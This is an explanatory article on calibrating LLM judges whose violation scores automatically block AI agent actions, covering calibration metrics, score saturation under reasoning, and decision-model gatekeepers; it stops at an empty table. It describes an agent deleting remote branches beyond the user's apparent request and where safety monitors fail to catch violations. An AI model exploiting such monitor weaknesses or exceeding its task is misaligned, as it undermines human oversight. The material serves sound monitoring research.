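# Calibration of LLM judges whose scores trigger automatic intervention

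## How a judge's score stops an agent, and what calibration means

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run shell commands, edit files and send requests to other services. Developers who let agents work for long stretches cannot ask a person to approve every step. Approval prompts also protect less than one might hope, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of them. A common substitute is a judge, a second language model that reads each proposed action and estimates how likely it is to be a violation, meaning an action that the policy in force forbids. This estimate is the violation score. When it reaches a preset threshold, software intervenes without waiting for a person.

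Such a system depends on the score's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probability matches the observed frequency, so about 30% of the actions that a well-calibrated judge scores 0.3 should turn out to be violations. Discrimination is how well the score ranks violations above harmless actions. A judge can have either property without the other, though people often treat them as one thing called accuracy or reliability.

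### One action through the chain

In one case from Anthropic's log of agent incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a codebase, and a remote branch is stored on the server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a name pattern and issued a command to delete every branch that matched. The user may have meant only the local copies.

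Before such a command runs, the surrounding software assembles the judge's input. In Anthropic's design, the judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. It therefore sees a vague request and a bulk deletion, but not the agent's reasons for thinking the deletion is acceptable. Other designs show the judge more, such as the guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026), which also receives the agent's current observation of its environment.

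Suppose the judge returns a violation score of 0.72 and the threshold is 0.5. The software makes one comparison and stops the deletion. Had the score been 0.45, the branches would be gone. (Anthropic's judge emits a yes or a no in place of a number, so the wording of its instructions does the work of a threshold.)

Stopping an agent can mean blocking the action, undoing it afterwards, attaching a warning, pausing the run or handing the decision to a person. *DreamGuard* passes an action, blocks it, or holds it when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. The judge in *AgentTrust* (2026) chooses among allow, warn, block and review. Claude Code tells a blocked agent to look for a safer path, and a person takes over only after repeated denials.

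A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a risk score in this range, but the bands in its prompt describe impact, from "minimal" to severe. A 0.9 therefore means that the action could do great damage, not that it has a 90% chance of breaking a rule. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 3. Its description of a 3 covers both a concrete but limited risk and conflicting evidence, so the same score can reflect either severity or uncertainty. Software can compare such scores with a threshold, but nobody can assess their calibration until someone has worked out how often each score goes with a violation.

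### The four outcomes

Every comparison with the threshold ends in one of four ways. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 actions.

| | Violations | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above threshold: software intervenes | 80 caught | 198 false alarms | 278 |
| Score below threshold: action runs | 20 missed | 9,702 rightly passed | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

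The miss rate is the share of violations that the software fails to stop, here 20 of 100, or 20%, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the software stops, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Together, these two rates are the operating point, and moving the threshold lowers one while raising the other. Precision is the share of interventions that stop a real violation, here 80 of 278, or 29%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations, 1% in this table.

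Precision depends heavily on the base rate of violations, which the judge does not control. If violations fall to 1 in 1,000 actions at the same operating point, then in 10,000 actions the software catches 8 of 10 violations and stops about 200 harmless actions, so precision drops to roughly 4%. Real base rates may be even lower. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of internal coding runs, or at most about one per 10,000 runs, and that many of those alerts came from deliberate internal testing. Alerts are not violations, so this rate is only a rough guide to the base rate.

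### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

The formal definition of calibration is short. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, write it for a score $s$ and an event as

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{score} = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. One example is a set of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 days with a forecast between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly low. Calibration is a property of a long run of scores, so one wrongly stopped deletion doesn't show whether a judge is well calibrated.

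Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ignoring ties, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless action. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Two invented judges show how far the properties can come apart. Both score the same ten actions, two of which are violations.

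| | Score on the 2 violations | Score on the 8 harmless actions | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant judge | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | 0.5 |
| Low-scoring judge | 0.10 | 0.01 | no | 1 |

The constant judge scores all ten actions 0.20 and is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of them are violations. But it is useless for deciding which actions to stop, since any threshold stops all ten or none. The low-scoring judge is badly calibrated, because every action it scores at 0.10 is a violation. It catches no violations at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.05 it stops every violation and nothing else.

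The constant judge's fault is more serious than the low-scoring judge's. An operator with some labelled examples can rescale the low-scoring judge's scores or just move the threshold, but no adjustment to the constant judge's scores can separate actions that received the same score.

### Confidence in a verdict is a different number

Many judges return a verdict and a confidence, which is the judge's estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. *AgentTrust* prompts its judge for both. If a judge is 90% confident in a "safe" verdict, the violation score is 0.1. Software that compared the raw confidence with a threshold instead would stop the actions the judge was most confident were safe.

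Converting between the two numbers is easy when there are only two verdicts. The harder trouble is that published calibration figures often describe confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, for example, compare each model's confidence in its predicted class with how often that class is right. That measure pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and pooling can hide a large error. Imagine 1,000 verdicts, all at 90% confidence:

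- 900 are "safe", and 855 of those (95%) are right
- 100 are "violation", and 45 of those (45%) are right

Of the 1,000 verdicts, 900 are right, so confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the software stops the actions with a violation score of 0.9, and fewer than half of those are violations. For automatic intervention, the measure to check is therefore calibration of the violation score. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish binary calibration error, which applies to the violation score, from confidence calibration error, and warn that the two differ even when there are only two classes.

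### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the scored actions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of violations, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions, $M$ the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of actions in bin $m$, $\bar{s}_m$ their average violation score and $\bar{y}_m$ the share of them that are violations. An invented set of 1,000 actions gives:

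| Score range | Actions | Average score | Violations | Observed share | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 50 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.034 (3.4%), and Liu and colleagues treat values above 10% as poor. The ECE is low because the 900 easy actions in the top row have most of the weight in the average. The judge is overconfident on the actions that trigger intervention. With a threshold of 0.5, the software intervenes on the 50 actions in the bottom two rows, where the average score is 0.72 but only 21 actions (42%) are violations.

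Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that changing the number of bins used to compute ECE, or switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of examples, can change which method ranks best. A small difference in ECE between two judges is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and what happened, with 1 standing for a violation and 0 for a harmless action:

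$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster minimises its expected value only by giving the true probabilities. Its main use here is that it splits into parts, a result of A. H. Murphy's from 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the scores and the observed violation rates. It is the calibration error, so despite the name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the violation rates in the different bins lie from the overall base rate; it is zero when a high score and a low score go with the same risk. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it depends only on the actions. (With binned scores the split is exact only if all scores within a bin are equal.)

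Applied to the ten-action example, the split explains something that the total hides:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant judge | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Low-scoring judge | 0.162 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.162 | 0.188 |

The two judges have almost the same Brier score, and the useless judge has the better ECE. Only the resolution column shows which judge can tell a violation from a harmless action.

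Something very close to this happens with real models. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested scores that decide whether software acts on a model's answer or sends it to a person. A language model with 2 billion parameters answered questions, almost all of them on reading comprehension, and got 81% right. When the same model judged its own answers in a separate call, its ECE was 0.07. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a worse ECE, 0.22, but better resolution, 0.064 against the judge's 0.029. When the accepted answers had to be 95% accurate, the classifier let 62.1% of all answers through without review, and the judge let through 0.5%.

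This is partly because the judge used only 13 distinct values across 10,705 answers, most of them close to the base rate, so it came close to giving every answer the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by current standards, and it was judging whether answers were correct, not detecting violations, so these numbers should not be applied to agent monitoring. The pattern is still a reason to distrust any ECE reported without a measure of discrimination.

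### When violations are rare

Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is a violation and a judge scores every action 0. All the scores fall in one bin, where the average score is 0 and the observed share of violations is 0.001, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.001. The judge misses every violation. If it scored every action 0.001 instead, its ECE would be exactly 0, and it would still catch no violations at any useful threshold.

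Suppose a judge scores 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations. It gives 0.5 to 9 of the violations and to 91 harmless actions, and 0 to everything else. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches 90% of the violations and flags fewer than 1% of the harmless actions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.004, four times that of a judge that always returns 0.

This happens because ECE measures absolute gaps, and absolute gaps between small numbers are small. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) compare two cases in *TCE*. An average score of 0.49 where the true rate is 0.50 has a gap of 0.01. An average score of 0.0001 where the true rate is 0.01 has a slightly smaller gap, 0.0099, although it understates the risk a hundredfold. As a result, they point out, if ECE falls from one month to the next in a deployed system, the scores may have improved or violations may have become rarer.

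Changing the bins does not fix the measure. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) notes that bins of equal size still contain mostly negative cases when the data are lopsided, and proposes an ECE with different weights. Matsubara and colleagues replace the gap with a statistical test and report the percentage of scores that the test rejects. Their measure exposes a judge that always returns 0, because a single violation in the sample is enough to reject a probability of zero. It would pass a judge that always returns 0.001, because that judge is calibrated. The Brier score can also mislead. At this base rate, the judge that always returns 0 gets a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent, but the uncertainty term alone is 0.000999.

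### Errors near the threshold

An intervention depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Suppose one judge gives 0.10 to 200 actions that are violations 20% of the time, and another gives 0.45 to 200 actions that are violations 55% of the time. Both errors are 0.10 and add the same amount to the ECE. With a threshold of 0.5, the first error changes no decision, because 0.10 and 0.20 are both below it. The second lets through 200 actions that a calibrated score of 0.55 would have stopped, and 110 of them are violations.

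*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which an event happens 75% of the time and the decision threshold is also 0.75. A forecast that always gives 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. If the forecast is instead just below 0.75 whenever the event will happen and just above 0.75 whenever it will not, the scores have barely changed but every decision is wrong.

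ECE does register that failure. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that the expected loss from applying the threshold to the scores as they stand exceeds the loss from the best possible reinterpretation of those scores by at most the ECE. This is a reason to want a low ECE, but the guarantee is limited because it only compares uses of the same scores. A constant score has no better use, even when a different judge would have caught the violations.

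They propose the Cutoff Calibration Error, a measure better suited to interventions. For every possible range of scores, add up the differences between outcome and score for the actions in that range, then divide by the total number of actions. The Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest absolute value among these results. Unlike ECE, it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample even when scores vary continuously. It still averages over all actions, so the error among the stopped actions alone may be much larger. In the four-bin table, actions scoring 0.5 or higher include 21 violations, but their scores imply 36. The difference is 0.015 per action overall but 0.30 per intervention, because only 5% of actions score that high.

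AUROC can similarly hide poor performance at a particular threshold, because it averages over all thresholds. In Alves and Vermeersch's tests, a score built from the probabilities of the answer's own words had an AUROC of 0.80, modestly below the trained classifier's 0.88. But at the 95% accuracy target, the same score let through only 15.4% of answers, compared with 62.1% for the classifier.

So an operator should check the violation rate just above and just below the threshold in use, which requires labelled actions from a part of the scale where few actions fall. In the four-bin table, 21 of the 50 actions that triggered an intervention were violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true precision of about 28% to 57%. Labelling another thousand actions at random would add only about 50 from above the threshold.

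## Where the score comes from and which scores can carry a threshold

A threshold can separate two actions only if the judge gave them different scores. How often it does so depends largely on how the software gets a number out of the judge. Six methods are in common use, and they need different things from the operator. (A token is the word or word fragment in which a language model reads and writes, and a pass is one run of the input through the model.)

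| Source of the score | Access needed | Labelled examples | Computing cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated in text | Text output | None | A short generated answer |
| Probability of the label token | Token probabilities | None | One pass |
| Verdict after written reasoning | Text output, or token probabilities for a finer score | None | Often hundreds of generated tokens |
| Agreement over samples or judges | Text output | None | One full call per sample or judge |
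| Classifier on the hidden state | The model's internal activations | Tens of thousands in the studies below | Little beyond one pass |
| Decision model | A hosted service or open weights | None | One pass |

The third column counts only the examples needed to produce a score. Checking a threshold takes labelled actions whichever method the operator picks.

### A number stated in text

The prompt asks the judge for a verdict and a probability, the judge writes something like "85", and software extracts the number. This works with any model that returns text, but models tend to reuse a few numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-32B classified the sentiment of short texts and stated its confidence. The model used eight different values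 across the whole data set, and more than half of its answers carried exactly 95%. The same pattern appeared on four data sets and with a second model.

Score collapse of this kind leaves fewer operating points. Suppose a judge's highest score is 95 and 3% of harmless actions receive it. A threshold of 95 gives a false-alarm rate of 3%, and any higher threshold never triggers an intervention. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless actions therefore has no usable threshold.

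In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared confidence scores that a model states with scores taken from its token probabilities. They asked QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label texts safe or unsafe and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. They then set the threshold to flag at most 1% of the safe texts and measured recall, the share of unsafe texts it still caught. With reasoning switched off, the stated scores gave an average recall of 10.0%, and recall was zero on five of the nine test sets. With the same prompt, scores from the token probabilities gave a recall of 30.6%. The two scores ranked the texts in broadly similar order (their rank correlation averaged above 0.8), so Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarse steps of the stated numbers.

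Token probabilities can partly repair a stated score. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to weight the digits the model could have written, which turns a few round numbers into a finer scale. Their method beat plain stated confidence by 2.3 points on a summary measure of how accuracy improves as the software declines more of the uncertain cases. It needs no extra computation, but it loses the one clear advantage of asking for a number in text, which is that token probabilities aren't required.

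### The probability of the label token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. To use this, the software gives the judge the policy and the action, then supplies the beginning of the judge's answer up to the point where the label belongs. It reads the probabilities of the two permitted labels and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) + P(\text{safe} \mid x)}$$

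Here $x$ is everything the judge has read and $s$ is the violation score. If $P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)$ is 0.60 and $P(\text{safe} \mid x)$ is 0.20, the score is $0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75$, and the remaining 0.20, which the model assigned to other words, is ignored. In Chegini and colleagues' experiments, the two labels' probabilities added up to nearly 1 because the prompt allowed only those two answers.

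The result can take practically any value between 0 and 1, and the judge does not have to generate anything. The operator needs an interface that returns token probabilities, which many hosted models don't offer. The result reflects the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the next word, and the formula does not ensure that this matches how often such actions are violations.

Which tokens the software counts also matters. Alves and Vermeersch scored a model's answers by the average probability of their tokens, a related method for longer outputs. The AUROC was 0.80 when they averaged over only the answer, but 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model generated, about four-fifths of which was formatting and an explanatory sentence. The same mistake is easy to make with a judge that returns a structured record with several fields.

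### A verdict after written reasoning

Many newer judges write out an argument before they rule. Software can still read the label-token probability afterwards, only now $x$ includes the argument.

Chegini and colleagues tested general models, dedicated reasoning models and fine-tuned models with reasoning on and off. The two tasks were detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that the supplied documents do not support. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, by up to 11.1% for the fine-tuned models, but it usually lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. For example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

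With reasoning on and the usual threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe ones. When the threshold was set to allow only 1% false alarms, the model missed more than four-fifths of the unsafe texts it had caught before, and it caught none on two of the nine test sets. Even with 5% false alarms allowed, average recall was only 46.0%.

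For QwQ-32B, reasoning cut the recall of the label-token score from 30.6% to 16.8% but raised the recall of the stated number from 10.0% to 15.5%. So an operator who can only read text may gain a little from reasoning at a strict threshold, while one who can read token probabilities usually does better without it.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case among guard models for assistants that handle both text and images. The reasoning guard has 3 billion parameters and writes about 238 tokens before each verdict. It scored 99.8% of cases at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1%.

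Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and generates no text. It combines the request, the response and any image into one internal representation, which a small trained component converts into a probability of harm. Na trained it on the same 123,093 examples as the reasoning guard, but without the written reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when Na let it abstain on the half of the cases where it was least confident, so its confidence does help identify its errors.

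The two guards were close in overall quality, measured by F1 (a combination of precision and recall). ResponseGuard scored 77.31 on harmful responses and 75.91 on harmful requests, while the reasoning guard scored 76.56 and 78.71. ResponseGuard was much faster, taking 68 milliseconds per verdict compared with about 10 seconds for the reasoning guard. An agent that waits 10 seconds before each of 200 actions spends over half an hour waiting.

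The two guards also differ in base model and training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Na reports recall at 1% false alarms only for the reasoning guard, so the evidence for using ResponseGuard at strict thresholds is its calibration and the spread of its scores. Na and Chegini et al. both tested open models on content moderation and similar tasks. It is not known whether the scores of a current frontier model that reasons about an agent's shell commands saturate in the same way, but the operator can easily check by plotting them.

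### Why reasoning can raise accuracy and leave no usable threshold

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how the violations rank against the few harmless actions with the highest scores. A judge's accuracy can therefore improve while its recall at that false-alarm rate gets worse.

An invented test has 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless actions. The direct judge spreads its scores out, while the reasoning judge gives 0.99 to everything it flags.

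| | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations scored 0.5 or higher | 750 | 850 |
| Harmless actions scored 0.5 or higher | 200 | 100 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Violations caught with at most 10 false alarms | 400 | 0 |

The reasoning judge is better on both rows at a threshold of 0.5, but its 100 false alarms have the same score as its 850 catches. To cut false alarms from 100 to 10, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.99, which also eliminates all 850 catches.

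The saturation itself has a simple cause. Call the written reasoning $r$. The judge's overall probability that an action is unsafe is an average over all the arguments it might have written:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

The judge writes only one argument, and the software reads $P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$ for that argument instead of this average. If the argument concludes that the command goes beyond what the user asked for, the label that follows is almost certainly "unsafe", even if the case looked doubtful at the start. Any doubt was about which argument the judge would write, and the software reads the score only after the judge has written it.

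Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after every token and measured the label probability at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of an "unsafe" label rose from 9% to 99%. The average across all false alarms climbed steadily towards certainty. Some of that climb is a result of selection, since a false alarm by definition ends above 50%, but selection doesn't explain why the average came so close to certainty.

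Chegini and colleagues checked whether the problem was only rounding by converting scores to log-odds, $\log(s/(1-s))$, which stretches out the ends of the scale and would show any useful differences between 0.99 and 0.9999. Reasoning still put more safe texts among the highest scores. The model's reasoning led to the wrong conclusion about those texts, so extra decimal places don't move them below the real violations.

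This doesn't happen on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at the strict threshold with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false-alarm rate was only 2.4% at a threshold of 0.5, so there were few confident mistakes to filter out. Saturated scores do little harm when reasoning removes nearly all the false alarms.

Chegini and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On a set of real chatbot conversations, this raised QwQ-32B's strict recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, though the models without reasoning still did better overall. Second, they averaged the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without. In their hallucination tests, the average matched or beat the better of the two runs, reaching 79.2% on CovidQA. An operator who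 wants the accuracy of reasoning and a working threshold can therefore get close to both by running the model twice.

### Agreement over repeated samples or several judges

If the uncertainty comes from which argument the judge happens to write, the software can run the judge $n$ times with some randomness and use the share of "violation" verdicts as the score. This share estimates the average in the formula above, and the method needs only text output. Alves and Vermeersch left such methods out of their comparison because the compute required grows with $n$.

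Five samples allow only six scores, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, so the scale is no finer than a stated number. The coarseness also makes the method hard to evaluate. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of cases declined, which gives only a few points when many cases share a score. Drawing straight lines between the points credits the method with settings that no threshold can reach. They recommend drawing a staircase, which avoids this problem. Switching between the two moved repeated sampling between first and last place among the methods they compared.

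A more basic obstacle is that judges usually give the same verdict when resampled. Na resampled the reasoning guard's argument five times for each case, and any two samples disagreed on the verdict for only 2.5% of text cases. The smallest possible split, four against one, makes 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so at most about 6% of text cases (2.5% divided by 40%) can have produced a split. The rest would score exactly 0 or 1. For images, where pairs disagreed 7.8% of the time, the ceiling is just under 20%.

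General chat models give different verdicts on identical calls a little more often. In *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, Kim and Qardahji (2026) ran the same call twice on 942 of Microsoft's internal checks. The verdict changed on 33 checks (3.5%) for GPT-5.5 and 47 (5.0%) for GPT-4.1 mini. Calling such a judge five times would cost five times as much and return the same verdict for the great majority of actions. A judge that misreads a policy will also probably misread it every time, so its unanimous verdicts can be mistaken for certainty.

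Disagreement among different judges can be more useful because their mistakes overlap less. Averaging their scores keeps more information than counting their votes, provided each judge's score is worth averaging. Chegini and colleagues give a small example by combining two runs of one model, each in a different mode.

### A classifier on the hidden state

A language model computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, at each token it processes. A classifier can be trained to predict a violation score, or the probability that an answer is correct, directly from these hidden states. The study by Alves and Vermeersch, whose main figures appeared earlier in the discussion of ECE, is the most direct comparison between this method and a prompted judge.

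The model in their tests was Gemma 2, and software graded its answers against reference answers. The classifier takes the 2,304 numbers of the final layer at the last token of the answer, rescales each one to a common range, and applies logistic regression:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the rescaled hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset (2,305 parameters in all), and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Producing the answers and hidden states for about 99,000 questions took 6 hours on one graphics processor, and fitting the classifier took under two minutes. The last token is the natural place to read the hidden state because it is the only position where the model has processed the question and the whole answer.

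The prompted judge wrote a short reason before its probability. Alves and Vermeersch also tested a number the model stated with its answer, the answer's token probabilities, classifiers given only the text, and an open decision model called Laya. The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that could skip human review using each score, while keeping those answers 90% or 95% accurate.

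| Score | ECE | AUROC | Let through at 90% | Let through at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompted judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Decision model (Laya) | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

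The three best-calibrated scores are also the three worst at ranking. The number stated with the answer took only 8 distinct values, fewer than the judge's 13. A threshold of 0.5 on that number would have let through 91% of the wrong answers.

The judge and Laya have the same ECE and nearly the same AUROC, but at the 90% target Laya lets through 57.3% of answers and the judge 0.5%. Laya's scores vary continuously, so an operator can find a threshold near the target. The judge gives only a few distinct scores, and none of them puts a threshold near the target. At 95% Laya fails too, because too many wrong answers get top scores. A score therefore needs both a fine scale and accurate ranking among the highest scores.

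The hidden-state classifier was poorly calibrated, but its underconfidence was harmless because it only sent too many borderline answers to a person. A two-parameter rescaling fixed this, reducing its ECE to 0.006 without changing the ranking. Its thresholds also held up on answers that had not been used to choose them, where the classifier let through 61.9% at the 95% target.

It is less certain how far the result extends, because it comes from one small model running at reduced numerical precision, and 98.5% of the test answers are from SQuAD, a data set in which each answer is a phrase in a given passage. On the 164 questions from a second data set, about common misconceptions, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the classifier (0.66 against 0.62), but the error margins were wide and overlapped.

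The comparison also favored the hidden-state classifier because it had been trained on tens of thousands of graded answers and the judge on none. The text-only classifiers, which had the same labels but no access to the hidden state, closed about half the AUROC gap between the judge and the hidden-state classifier. Labels therefore explain part of the gap, and the hidden state seems to explain the rest.

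The classifier still had the highest AUROC, 0.83, on six question-answering data sets it had not trained on. But even with a newly chosen threshold, it could let through only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, compared with at most 0.4% for the other scores.

Labels are the main difficulty for agents. Software can grade a quiz answer against a reference, but someone has to decide whether deleting a branch broke the policy, and violations are rare. Alves and Vermeersch suggest that safety labels would turn their classifier into a risk score for actions, but they haven't tried it. ResponseGuard is the closest evidence that the approach carries over, since it also reads a trained score from internal representations. However, it scores harmful content and involves some retraining of the underlying model. Operators whose judge is a closed commercial model can't use hidden states.

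### Decision models

Since September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev, several developers have offered models that return probabilities instead of text. Developers also call these "System One" models, after the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, describes their interface. The software sends the material to judge, called the state, and one or more questions with fixed answers. A question can be yes or no, a choice among up to 255 named options, or a position on a scale of 2 to 10 levels. The model answers all the questions in a single pass.

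This gives a continuous score cheaply, without labels and without access to token probabilities or hidden states. The vendors' main promise is that the probabilities are calibrated. *TypedBench* notes that existing evaluations did not test this directly. The independent tests that have appeared since Jev's release give a mixed picture:

- *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) ran Jev on 37 data sets. Its probabilities over multiple options were well calibrated, but its yes/no probabilities needed tuned thresholds. On a set of unfair contract terms, tuning raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75.
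- Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared Jev's scores with human assessments of whether a text is relevant to a search query. Of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9, 66% were relevant. Lin found that this was mostly an error of scale, which a simple correction largely removed.
- *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested image tasks, where a later version of Jev had an average ECE of 4.5%.
- Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, checked whether every returned option has the right probability, and found a distortion that fits a hidden third answer, "I don't know", which Jev leaves out. Restoring it raised the median agreement with the true probabilities from 0.771 to 0.978 on multiple-choice questions.

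The yes/no result matters most for intervention, because "does this action break the policy?" is a yes/no question. Porcedda's finding is relevant to the same cases. If a model cannot answer "insufficient evidence", it has to split that doubt between "yes" and "no", and the threshold is then applied to a score that partly reflects missing information.

Models that write text are sometimes better calibrated. Jev scored 83 out of 100 in September on the calibration part of *Jev-class models* (2026), an independent ranking by Benchmark Heaven. Two general language models scored higher, GPT-5.6 Luna with 90 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 97. Jev came first overall because the ranking also counts speed and cost.

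### Microsoft-Decision-1 as a gatekeeper

Microsoft released its own decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October 2026. Microsoft made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to score fixed answers in one pass. Microsoft says it had the highest average accuracy in a comparison on 36 benchmarks. It came third on calibration in the same comparison, with a score of 92.2, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the launch, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시*. Park also reports that the day after the launch, Benchmark Heaven's independent ranking placed it only seventh of 14 comparable models on capability, with 70.8 points against Jev's 77.1.

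Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) proposes putting the model between an agent and its tools. Before each action, the software sends the model the user's task, the context the agent has read, and the proposed action. In one example, the task is to refund a damaged $45 item, and the agent proposes a refund of $450. Keeping the task separate from the context should help the model notice when an action comes from an instruction hidden in an email or web page rather than from the user.

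The software asks five questions in one request:

- Is the action within the scope of the task? (yes or no)
- Is it destructive? (yes or no)
- Does it follow an injected instruction? (yes or no)
- How risky is it? (low, medium, high or critical)
- What should happen? (allow, ask a human or block)

Ordinary code then compares the probabilities with fixed thresholds, and either allows the action, asks a person or blocks it. Microsoft claims a median response time of about 85 milliseconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens, so a million checks of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42. Microsoft also claims that the model's answer never changed when testers reworded or reordered the options, and that other disturbances changed 1.3% of answers on average.

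At that price, an operator can afford to check every action. But the proposal doesn't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Its demonstration covers five scenarios, which is enough to show that the software runs but too few to show much about how often it errs. Using five questions also complicates the threshold. If any one of the three yes/no answers can stop an action, and each wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, the gate may wrongly stop up to 3% of them.

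The answer to the risk question can also mislead. According to Park, the model's answer on a scale is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. With four levels numbered 0 to 3, an action that is equally likely to be medium or high risk gets 1.5, and so does one that is equally likely to be low or critical. An operator who cares about disasters should put the threshold on the probability of "critical", which the model also returns.

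Kim and Qardahji's test of Decision-1 comes closer to an operating point. They used it to grade agents and assistants on matters such as policy compliance and task completion, and compared it with 12 chat models as judges. This is again the company testing its own product, but the post is candid about the weaknesses. The model returns the probability that a response passes, and the default is to pass it at 0.75 or higher, which corresponds to a violation score of 0.25 or lower. Treating a failing response as a violation, the results were:

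| Pass threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
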